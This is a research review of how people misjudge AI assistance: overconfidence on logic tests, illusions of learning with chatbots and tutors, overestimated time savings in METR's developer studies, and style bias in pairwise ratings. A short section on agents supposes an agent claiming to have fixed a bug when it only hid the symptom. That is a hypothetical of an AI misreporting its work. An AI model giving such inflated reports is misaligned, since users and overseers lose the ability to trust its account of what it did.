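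They did overestimate how much the assistant helped. The difference between the two estimates implies they thought it gained them about five extra answers, but the comparison with Jansen's participants suggests it gained them three and a half.

The work may not have felt easy. Participants rated the difficulty of logic problems at 5.4 before the session and 5.7 after it. In the second study, people with AI took about 52 minutes and those without it took about 25. The experiment is strong evidence about overestimation but weak evidence about fluency, because it didn't vary how easy the replies were to read and didn't find that the assistant made the problems feel easier.

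### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Many readers learned of this experiment from headlines such as Hudson's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate themselves most, while the best performers overestimate themselves little or underestimate themselves. David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who described the effect in 1999, argued that people need much the same skills to do a task well as to recognize when they have done it badly. Critics reply that part of the pattern is a statistical artifact. The people with the lowest scores on any test include some who were unlucky, and if they guess that they did about as well as usual, they will appear to overestimate themselves.

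To deal with this problem, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model in which each person has a skill level *θ*. Their expected share of right answers is Φ(*θ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The share they think they got right is Φ((*θ* + *b*)/*σ*). A positive bias *b* raises everyone's estimate. The noise *σ* measures how little people know about their own skill, and when it is above 1, it pulls everyone's estimate toward 0.5. A Dunning-Kruger effect requires both a positive *b* and a *σ* above 1.

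For Jansen's participants, who had no AI, the model gave *b* = 0.23 and *σ* = 1.78. At those values, a person who gets 4 of the 20 problems right guesses about 7, and a person who gets 16 right guesses between 14 and 15. The weak performer overestimates and the strong one underestimates, as Dunning and Kruger described. For people using GPT-4o, the model gave *b* = 0.45 and *σ* = 1.01. A person who gets 10 right then guesses about 13, and one who gets 16 right guesses about 18, so both overestimate. The second study also found noise well above 1 without AI (1.53) and close to 1 with it (1.13).

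The effect shrank or disappeared with AI, but it did not reverse, which would have meant that the best performers overestimated themselves most. In both studies, the lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated their scores by more than the highest-scoring quarter did, partly because someone with 16 right answers out of 20 can overestimate by at most four.

The claim that the effect disappeared calls for caution, because people using the same assistant got very similar scores. In the first study, more than half scored 14, 15 or 16, and no one scored higher. The remaining differences may depend more on when people happened to overrule GPT-4o than on their skill at logic. People's estimates of their scores were also still correlated with their actual scores. The correlation was 0.34 with AI and 0.25 without, so estimates tracked performance slightly better with AI, if anything.

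The word "reversal" comes from the Aalto University release, which uses it for a different result. People who rated themselves as knowing more about AI tended to overestimate their scores more. This held in both studies for one of the questionnaire's three parts, technical understanding. The correlations were about 0.2, so these ratings account for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire also measures self-reported knowledge, and someone who rates their technical knowledge generously may well overestimate their score on a logic test too.

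The data support Koch's rejection of the popular claim that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. They also fit Koch's prediction that self-assessment follows output, since estimates and scores rose by almost the same amount. But Koch says the experiment shows that the gap between estimates and scores widens with AI, and in the second study it did not. Koch's model also predicts that people's confidence will fit their *own* competence less well. This experiment can't test that because no one who used the assistant had to solve the problems again without it.

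### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

If users mostly adopt the assistant's answers, they can judge their own work only as well as they judge the assistant. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge a language model's answers. Unlike Fernandes and colleagues, they varied the text people read. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

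Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. On the sensitivity measure, which runs from 0.5 to 1, the models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached readers.

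On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models' answers were right more often than they were. This overconfidence may be larger than in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55 percent of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50 percent. Someone who expected the models to do as well as chatbots usually do would have trusted them too much on these questions, but perhaps about the right amount on others.

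In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues asked the models to explain the same answer in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or unsure) with three lengths. The explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each participant saw only one version of any question.

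Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. Compared with the hypothesis that length makes no difference, the data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raise confidence more than short ones. The evidence that short explanations raise it more than a bare statement was even stronger. But long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their sensitivity to the difference averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

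Of the experiments with AI, this one comes closest to testing whether fluency causes the error, because it changed the presentation while keeping the question and answer the same. But a hundred words take more effort to read than nine, and they also contain reasons, which a careful reader ought to consider. People may have assumed that a source that can give several reasons probably knows the subject, as is often true of other people. The experiment shows that a style feature can raise confidence without improving judgment, but it does not show that ease of reading has this effect.

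Wording also had a large effect on people's trust, which was highest when the model's answers sounded sure and lowest when they sounded unsure. People reasonably relied on this wording, but the prompts had set how sure the answers sounded, regardless of the probability the model assigned to them. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the results, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match that probability. In those cases, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

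Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to choose an answer themselves, and honest wording did not help them choose better. They picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39 percent. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who don't know enough to choose a better one, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

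These participants judged the AI's answers, not their own ability. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the confidence an AI system expressed, and some of the change remained after the AI was gone. An assistant that always sounds sure could therefore make its users more confident in themselves, even if they never mistake its work for theirs.

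### Practice with AI and tests without it

To measure what students learn with AI, researchers have to take the assistant away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades. One group practiced with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and not answers, and a third without AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

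Students with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. On a later exam, which everyone took without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

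According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, students with the ordinary chatbot did not think it had caused them to learn less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but they had not done any better. Unlike the logic experiment, this one compares how people with and without AI felt after a test they all took alone, so it supports the second link of the chain more directly.

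The GPT Tutor students had just solved more than twice as many problems as their classmates, so it was reasonable for them to think they had learned more. They mistook performance for learning, two things that Soderstrom and Bjork distinguish. Success in practice may have caused this mistake, in which case an assistant that wrote clumsily but still helped students to the right answer would cause it too. The result therefore doesn't show that fluent prose was responsible.

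Two other studies compare assisted and unaided work, but their main results don't include how much people felt they had learned. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their immediate results, but once they no longer had it, they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse and gave up more readily. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, describes research on more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students. Students usually judge their progress by their homework marks, so if AI raises those marks while exam results fall, they will think they are improving even if they ignore how easy the work felt.

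Adults learning at work can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them knew. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution if asked. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but had also been told to work as fast as possible.

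In its summary of the experiment, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reports that engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the engineers without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that these engineers learned from fixing them.

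The engineers' scores varied widely with how they used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent, and seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood what it had written averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

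The four engineers who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their mistakes had the lowest scores, averaging 24 percent, and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. Their results suggest that people can struggle through a task with AI and still learn little. A user in their position might well feel that her effort had earned her some understanding.

The summary reports what the engineers learned but not what they thought they had learned, so its figures are evidence that an assistant can reduce learning, not that users misjudge how much they learn. An engineer who learns little from delegating a task can still judge that correctly, for example by saying afterwards, "I have no idea how Trio works."

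### Feeling that one has learned

Joo, Lee and Lee studied 88 students at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, measuring both how much the students learned and how much they felt they had learned. The study appeared in *Interactive Learning Environments* in June 2026, and the university described it in *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*. The researchers divided studying into reading about a concept, solving problems, and reviewing one's answers, and randomly assigned students to use GPT-4o at different stages.

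Students who used AI while solving problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it only while reading about the concept. Within the problem-solving group, students who usually relied heavily on AI tended to score lower, but they reported learning more and being more satisfied. The researchers suggest that clear, well-organized answers gave these students an illusion of understanding.

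The report's chain of claims predicts this pattern, including its third link, since the students who most overestimated their learning were also the most pleased. Illingworth (2026) concludes in a newsletter article, *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, that the tool causes the false confidence. The study can't establish that, because the researchers assigned the stage at which students used AI but not how much they relied on it. Students who find a subject hard may score lower because of that difficulty, and may also rely on AI more and be grateful for the help. With 88 students split by stage, the problem-solving group had a few dozen at most, so a handful of them could account for the result.

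*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 participants. Help from ChatGPT improved the essays people wrote but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or whether they could apply it elsewhere. People with ChatGPT also checked their own work less, which Fan and colleagues called metacognitive laziness. Although their essays were better, they reported no more interest in the task than people without ChatGPT.

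### When AI improves learning

Some experiments find that AI helps people learn, and in those cases users who feel they have learned more are right. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people studied with or without access to an AI assistant and then took a supervised test alone. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Most users said the assistant had helped, and on average they were correct.

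The largest gain comes from a tutor that physics teachers designed. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested it with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one week, half studied a topic at home with the tutor while the others learned it in class, working on problems in groups with help from instructors. The next week they swapped. The tutor ran on GPT-4, the model behind both of Bastani and colleagues' chatbots. The teachers wrote worked solutions into its instructions, so it didn't have to solve the problems itself, and told it to go through them one step at a time without revealing the whole solution.

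With the tutor, students' median gain from pre-test to post-test was more than twice as large as in class, and most spent less time. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated. The comparison was demanding because the class used the kind of active teaching that had taught students more than a polished lecture in Deslauriers and colleagues' experiment. Students in that experiment preferred the lecture, but students in this study felt better about the method that taught them more, so a course survey would have favored it.

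Kestin and colleagues tested students immediately after each lesson and covered only two topics, so their results don't show what students remembered by the end of the course. They asked students about engagement, motivation and enjoyment, but not about how much they thought they had learned. Students may also have benefited from working at home at their own pace, regardless of what the tutor wrote.

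The design of the tutors probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between this result and Bastani and colleagues'. Both guarded tutors gave guidance without simply handing over solutions, yet one beat a good class and the other only matched practice without AI. The experiments also differed in the subjects taught, the lessons and the students, who were Harvard undergraduates in one and high-school students in the other. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to schools, reviewed such experiments in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) and similarly found that tutors built on proven teaching methods show promise, while general-purpose chatbots without such guidance can harm learning.

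The two guarded tutors matter more to the question of misjudgment than the ordinary chatbot does. Students had a favorable impression of both, although only one produced real gains and students imagined the gains from the other. A developer therefore can't rely on favorable impressions to determine whether a tutor produces real gains.

### Stronger models

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old by late-2026 standards. Current models would probably get nearly all of the law-school problems right. A user who copied 19 correct answers and, like people in the second study, guessed that she had 17 right would underestimate her score by two. Much of the overestimation in these experiments came from people who expected the assistant to be better than it was, and assistants have since improved.

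Stronger models do less to improve users' sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models' rare mistakes can still read like their right answers, and users have fewer chances to learn what those mistakes look like. A user could reasonably stop checking for mistakes, which does little harm when the stakes are low. In work where a single error can cause serious harm, she would still miss it, even though she has good reason to be confident in a model that is usually right.

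More accurate AI probably won't solve the problem with learning. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 got only about half of the mathematics problems right, according to The Hechinger Report. Some of the harm may therefore have come from studying wrong solutions, which a newer model would prevent. But the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could already write correct code for both tasks, and the engineers who used it still learned less. If a model never makes mistakes, students also lose one of the few reasons they have to go back to the textbook. Coding agents, which write and test whole programs on their own, leave users even less to practice.

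Newer products also make it easier to study with AI in the ways associated with better results. Anthropic points to learning modes in its own coding tool and in ChatGPT that aim to build understanding. But users have to choose these modes, and in Bastani and colleagues' study, students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they were learning any less. Students who see no problem have little reason to switch to a mode that makes them do more of the work.

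## Do people overestimate the time and effort AI saves them?

In early 2025, a group of experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the experiment at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. When the developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running the Claude models of the time.

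The developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 percent, and after the experiment they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes, but the developers believed it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

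The 80 minutes is calculated from a survey at the end, in which each developer gave one number for the whole experiment, such as 2 if AI had made the work twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made it half as fast. A saving of 20 percent corresponds to 1.25. A developer who gave that answer may have remembered the 119-minute task as shorter than it was, or may have known that it took 119 minutes but believed it would have taken 149 without AI.

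The second error seems more likely. The developers logged their time on each task, and the logs closely matched recordings of their screens. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 24 percent according to the logs and 25 percent according to the recordings. But the developers could not measure how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Memory may still have contributed, since some gave their exit interviews about six weeks after their last task.

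The 19 percent figure is corrected for task difficulty, because the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder. Without the correction, comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent. Becker and colleagues made the correction by fitting the equation log *T* = *α* + *β*·AI + *δ*·log *F*, where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The slowdown is then *e*^*β* − 1. The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They could tell long tasks from short ones, and were wrong mainly about the difference AI would make.

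### Effort, expectation and guesswork

One explanation is that the developers judged time by effort. One told Becker and colleagues that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he "didn't really think about some of the problems". A third noticed no difference. In recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often. If time spent waiting feels shorter than time spent thinking hard, a task could take longer with AI but seem quicker.

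This would be a clear case of ease inflating perceived progress, but Becker and colleagues did not test it. They found that 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the experiment. Some may have wrongly thought it saved time, while others may have knowingly accepted a few extra minutes in exchange for easier work, which would not be a mistake.

Prior expectations explain the result at least as well as a feeling of ease does. The developers' estimate of the time saved barely changed, from 24 percent before the work to 20 percent after it. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the saving, and those in economics predicted 39 percent and those in machine learning 38 percent. These experts had not done the tasks, so a feeling of ease could not have misled them. In the logic experiment with GPT-4o, most of the overestimation was also present before people started.

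The developers also had little chance of noticing that AI slowed them down. Each completed about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours. A 19 percent difference is very hard to notice among so few tasks of such different lengths. Even the full set of 246 tasks only narrowed the slowdown to between 2 and 39 percent. Developers estimating AI's effect had to rely mostly on what they had expected and the episodes they remembered. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours with an unfamiliar tool. Another wasted at least an hour on AI before giving up and solving the problem himself. To estimate the average correctly, developers would have to weigh both kinds of episode properly.

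The mistaken belief may have contributed to the slowdown. The developers did not have to use AI when it was available, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and identified five as likely, including overoptimism. The others include the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions developers accepted less than 44 percent of the time.

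### Why no one knows the size of the gap today

The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with tools far behind the current ones, so their slowdown doesn't show whether today's tools save time. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI agents were completing some software projects that take people days or weeks. The experiment is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

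METR began a second experiment in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. For the 10 developers who had also been in the first experiment, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

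The true gain was probably larger than measured, because developers kept some of the tasks where AI would save the most time out of the experiment. According to METR (2026), 30 to 50 percent of them said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

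Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. Across all ten, it saves 24 percent. If she submits only the first eight, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of only 10 percent. This argument holds only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overestimate how much it helps. METR thinks they can, and calls its results a likely lower bound.

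Agents also made time harder to record. Some developers worked on one task while an agent ran on another, and then found it difficult to say how long either had taken. Developers in this position may have to rely on their impression of how productive they were.

The size of today's perception gap is therefore unknown. Measuring it requires comparing the time people believe they saved with the time they actually saved, and METR no longer has a trustworthy figure for the actual savings. Some developers in the later experiment reported very high speedups. They may have been exaggerating, or they may have been among the people AI helps most. It also wouldn't make sense to subtract 39 percentage points from every current estimate, because that error came from 16 people using the tools of early 2025 and need not apply to other people or newer tools.

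Comparing two AI models avoids the problem that people refuse to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot is evidence that assistants are improving quickly, but it does not show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

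### Small tasks

People also expect too much of AI on tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 American adults. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, correcting a misspelled word and summarizing a short article. The assistant was GPT-4o, in a chat window on the same page.

In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take and how much mental effort they would require. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks with or without AI.

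| Average per task | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort, 1 to 7 | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort, 1 to 7 | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues call it a speedup illusion when people predict that AI will save them more time than it does, and an offloading illusion when they make the same error about effort. The two illusions had different causes. People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but thought working with AI would take half as long as it did. They correctly predicted how little effort they would need with AI, but overestimated how much they would need without it.

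People spent much of the unexpected time using the chat window. They took 48.7 seconds on average to write a prompt, although they copied 41 percent of the prompts straight from the instructions. On the easier version of each task, AI made them 10 seconds slower. Newer models probably would not change this much, because asking a better model to add 27 and 56 takes just as long.

AI cut effort by about 26 percent and time by about 8 percent, though the time saving could be due to chance. This supports the first step in the argument, that help from an assistant makes work feel easier, and shows that work can feel easier without getting comparably faster. Someone who judged the time saved by the effort saved would have overestimated it by a factor of about three. However, in the two experiments that let people choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those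 who didn't. They may have used AI because they found the task hard, so the experiment that assigned AI at random is better evidence.

The predictions and timings came from different samples, with 307 people in both. The comparison shows that predictions were too optimistic on average, but it doesn't show that any particular person misjudged their own time. People also made the predictions without doing the tasks, so the result concerns what they expect from AI rather than their sense of progress after using it.

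The third experiment tested whether experience corrects the expectation. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had used AI chose it again 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. The easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had used AI agreed with this less strongly. Another group, which had done no tasks beforehand, used AI about as often as those who had worked alone, so the difference came from using AI.

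Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overrate it and so use it more. The experiment covers only the first few minutes of this loop. People may have kept using the chat window just because they had already used it twice. Most people in both groups still agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, so using AI weakened a correct belief without reversing it. The participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake, and wasting ten seconds gives people little reason to change their habits.

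### Faster work and more valuable work

Early in 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more *value* respondents produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

AI can speed up a person's work much more than it increases the value of that work. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a website. Suppose she spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual research, which AI does not speed up, and four hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on the website without AI, and if it does little for her research, the value of her work has hardly changed.

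In its May 2026 note, METR works out how speed and value are related with an example. An engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. An AI tool then halves the time for a code change, so she finishes four documents and eight code changes.

Her *old* day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33 percent. Her *new* day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50 percent. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41 percent. The figure for old tasks is lower than this because it leaves out the benefit of shifting to work that AI has made faster, and the figure for new tasks is higher because it values that work by the time it used to take.

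Different measures of the gain from AI diverge as AI gets faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 percent on old tasks, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on new tasks. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it much quicker. People can do such work very fast and get little value from it.

This ordering holds only if people know where AI helps and divide their time accordingly. Someone who misjudges which tasks AI speeds up may spend more time on the wrong ones, and the value of her work could then increase less than either measure of speed suggests. Misjudging time savings can therefore reduce the value of a person's work as well as make her account of it less accurate.

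METR ran into the same difficulty when it used an AI model's estimates instead of people's. It collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results. The estimates implied that the staff were 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because staff used the agent where they expected it to help and did some work they would otherwise have skipped.

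Several of the staff also estimated their own speedup on particular days, and every estimate was lower than the model's, so people's own estimates are not always the most optimistic ones. But they may have been unusually cautious because they worked for METR, which had discovered the perception gap. In the survey of 349 workers, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Consistent answers and accurate ones

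METR checked the survey for careless or contradictory answers and removed 10 of the 359 respondents. The remaining respondents' answers to the three questions about value were moderately correlated. This suggests that people were not picking numbers at random, but they could still have overestimated, since someone who doubles every estimate will also give consistent answers.

Some of the checks raised doubts. METR asked people how long it would have taken them to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of that value they could have produced in the same time. The two answers should have implied roughly the same gain, but they differed noticeably. METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

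Respondents estimated a year later that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when most developers in the first experiment were working more slowly with it. Both findings could be true, because they concern different people and different quantities. But respondents had much better tools by the time they gave the estimate, and may have overestimated how much the earlier ones helped.

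The sample is also biased. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey.

### Checking the estimates against output

Counting people's output avoids asking them what they would have done without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per person as in 2021 to 2024. Research also involves thinking, writing and running experiments, so research output has not necessarily grown as much.

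Kwa uses a standard economic model in which output is *c*^*β* × *o*^(1−*β*), where *c* is the amount of code, *o* is everything else and *β* is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. If that share was half and AI helps only with code, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, to allow for AI helping less with the most important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to around 2.

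In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output. Kwa's estimate is lower, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because it leaves out help with work other than coding. The estimate also depends partly on their beliefs, because the model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each part of the job. Kwa acknowledges that they may instead write more code because it has become more fun.

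When AI saves one employee time, it may create more work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A developer who reports writing code twice as fast may be right about her own speed but unaware of the extra hours her colleagues spend checking her code.

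The effect on a whole AI laboratory is even harder to measure. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using test results, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on employees' impressions.

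### When the agent reports on its own work

The errors described so far are people's own misjudgments, but users of agents also depend on what the agent tells them. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a bug when it has only hidden the symptom. A user who believed the report would overestimate what the session had achieved, even if she judged her own thinking perfectly. Fluent writing may make an exaggerated report more convincing, but a clumsily written one would also mislead someone who had no other information. The longer an agent works unsupervised, the more the user's sense of progress depends on its report and the less it depends on how the work felt. The remedy is to check the results, since reflecting more carefully on the session would not reveal the error.

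### What self-reports are good for

People's own answers are the best evidence on some questions, such as whether developers find work with AI more pleasant. METR's developers also turned down paid work that they would have had to do partly without AI. Such choices show that people value the tools, but not that the tools save as much time as they think. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of value, partly because employees don't receive most of the value of their work and so have no clear reason to put a price on it.

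Better questions can remove some errors. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed and to define it carefully, since many people think of speed unless told otherwise. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may see more of the results than the person doing the work. But managers can't observe what their teams would have done without AI, and they may have decided to buy the tools. Asking the same people the same question again would show whether their impressions are changing, though a rise could reflect better tools, growing enthusiasm or a move to tasks that suit AI.

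Self-reports can't establish how much time AI saves, and when the effect is modest, they can't establish whether it saves any. Measuring this requires comparing similar work done with and without AI, including the time spent writing prompts, checking output and fixing mistakes. A developer's statement that an assistant saved her an hour is a reason to make that comparison but can't replace it.

Becker and colleagues asked developers how much time they had saved, and Yu and colleagues asked people to predict how much they would save, but neither tested whether those who overestimated the saving then rated the assistant more highly. The closest evidence comes from the developers who kept using Cursor, but they may have done so because they found it easier.

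## Do people who compare answers reward style over correctness?

People who compare two answers reward style, and this sometimes leads them to choose the worse answer. In most of the data, though, any single feature of style has a small effect, and part of that effect is justified because well-presented answers are often better. Many of the people in these studies were annotators, so their choices are only indirect evidence of how users judge a session.

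### How style enters a choice

Researchers often describe a choice between two answers with an extended form of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ(*q*A − *q*B + *β*(*f*A − *f*B))

Here *q* is an answer's quality, and *f* is the amount of some style feature it has, such as length, formatting, confidence or tone, which can vary while correctness stays the same. *β* is how strongly the feature affects the rater's choice. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), turns the total into a probability. When the total is zero, the rater chooses each answer half the time.

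Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5, has one more unit of style, and *β* is 0.8. The total is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57, so people choose A about 57 percent of the time. If style had no effect, they would choose A 38 percent of the time.

Overrating two answers by the same amount doesn't change which one a user prefers. Suppose working with an assistant makes her feel so capable that she overrates every answer by one point. The extra point is in both *q*A and *q*B, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Her preference can change only if she overrates one answer more than the other. But scores and thumbs-ups for single answers are affected even when she overrates every answer equally, because a 3 becomes a 4.

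The third link of the chain is therefore weaker for comparisons than it first appears. Expecting too much of AI in general, as participants in the logic experiment did, won't make a reward model trained on comparisons favor fluent answers. Fluency can distort the choice only if one answer is more fluent than the other. But showing answers side by side also makes such differences easy to see, which may give them more weight, as Koriat's memory research suggested.

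For the effect of polish to cancel out, both answers must also gain the same amount from it. But polish could make the two answers look more alike by hiding the mistakes in the worse one. If the better answer is ahead by 1, it wins 73 percent of the time, but this falls to 62 percent if polish makes the gap look like 0.5. Raters then pick the worse answer more often, even though neither answer has an advantage in style.

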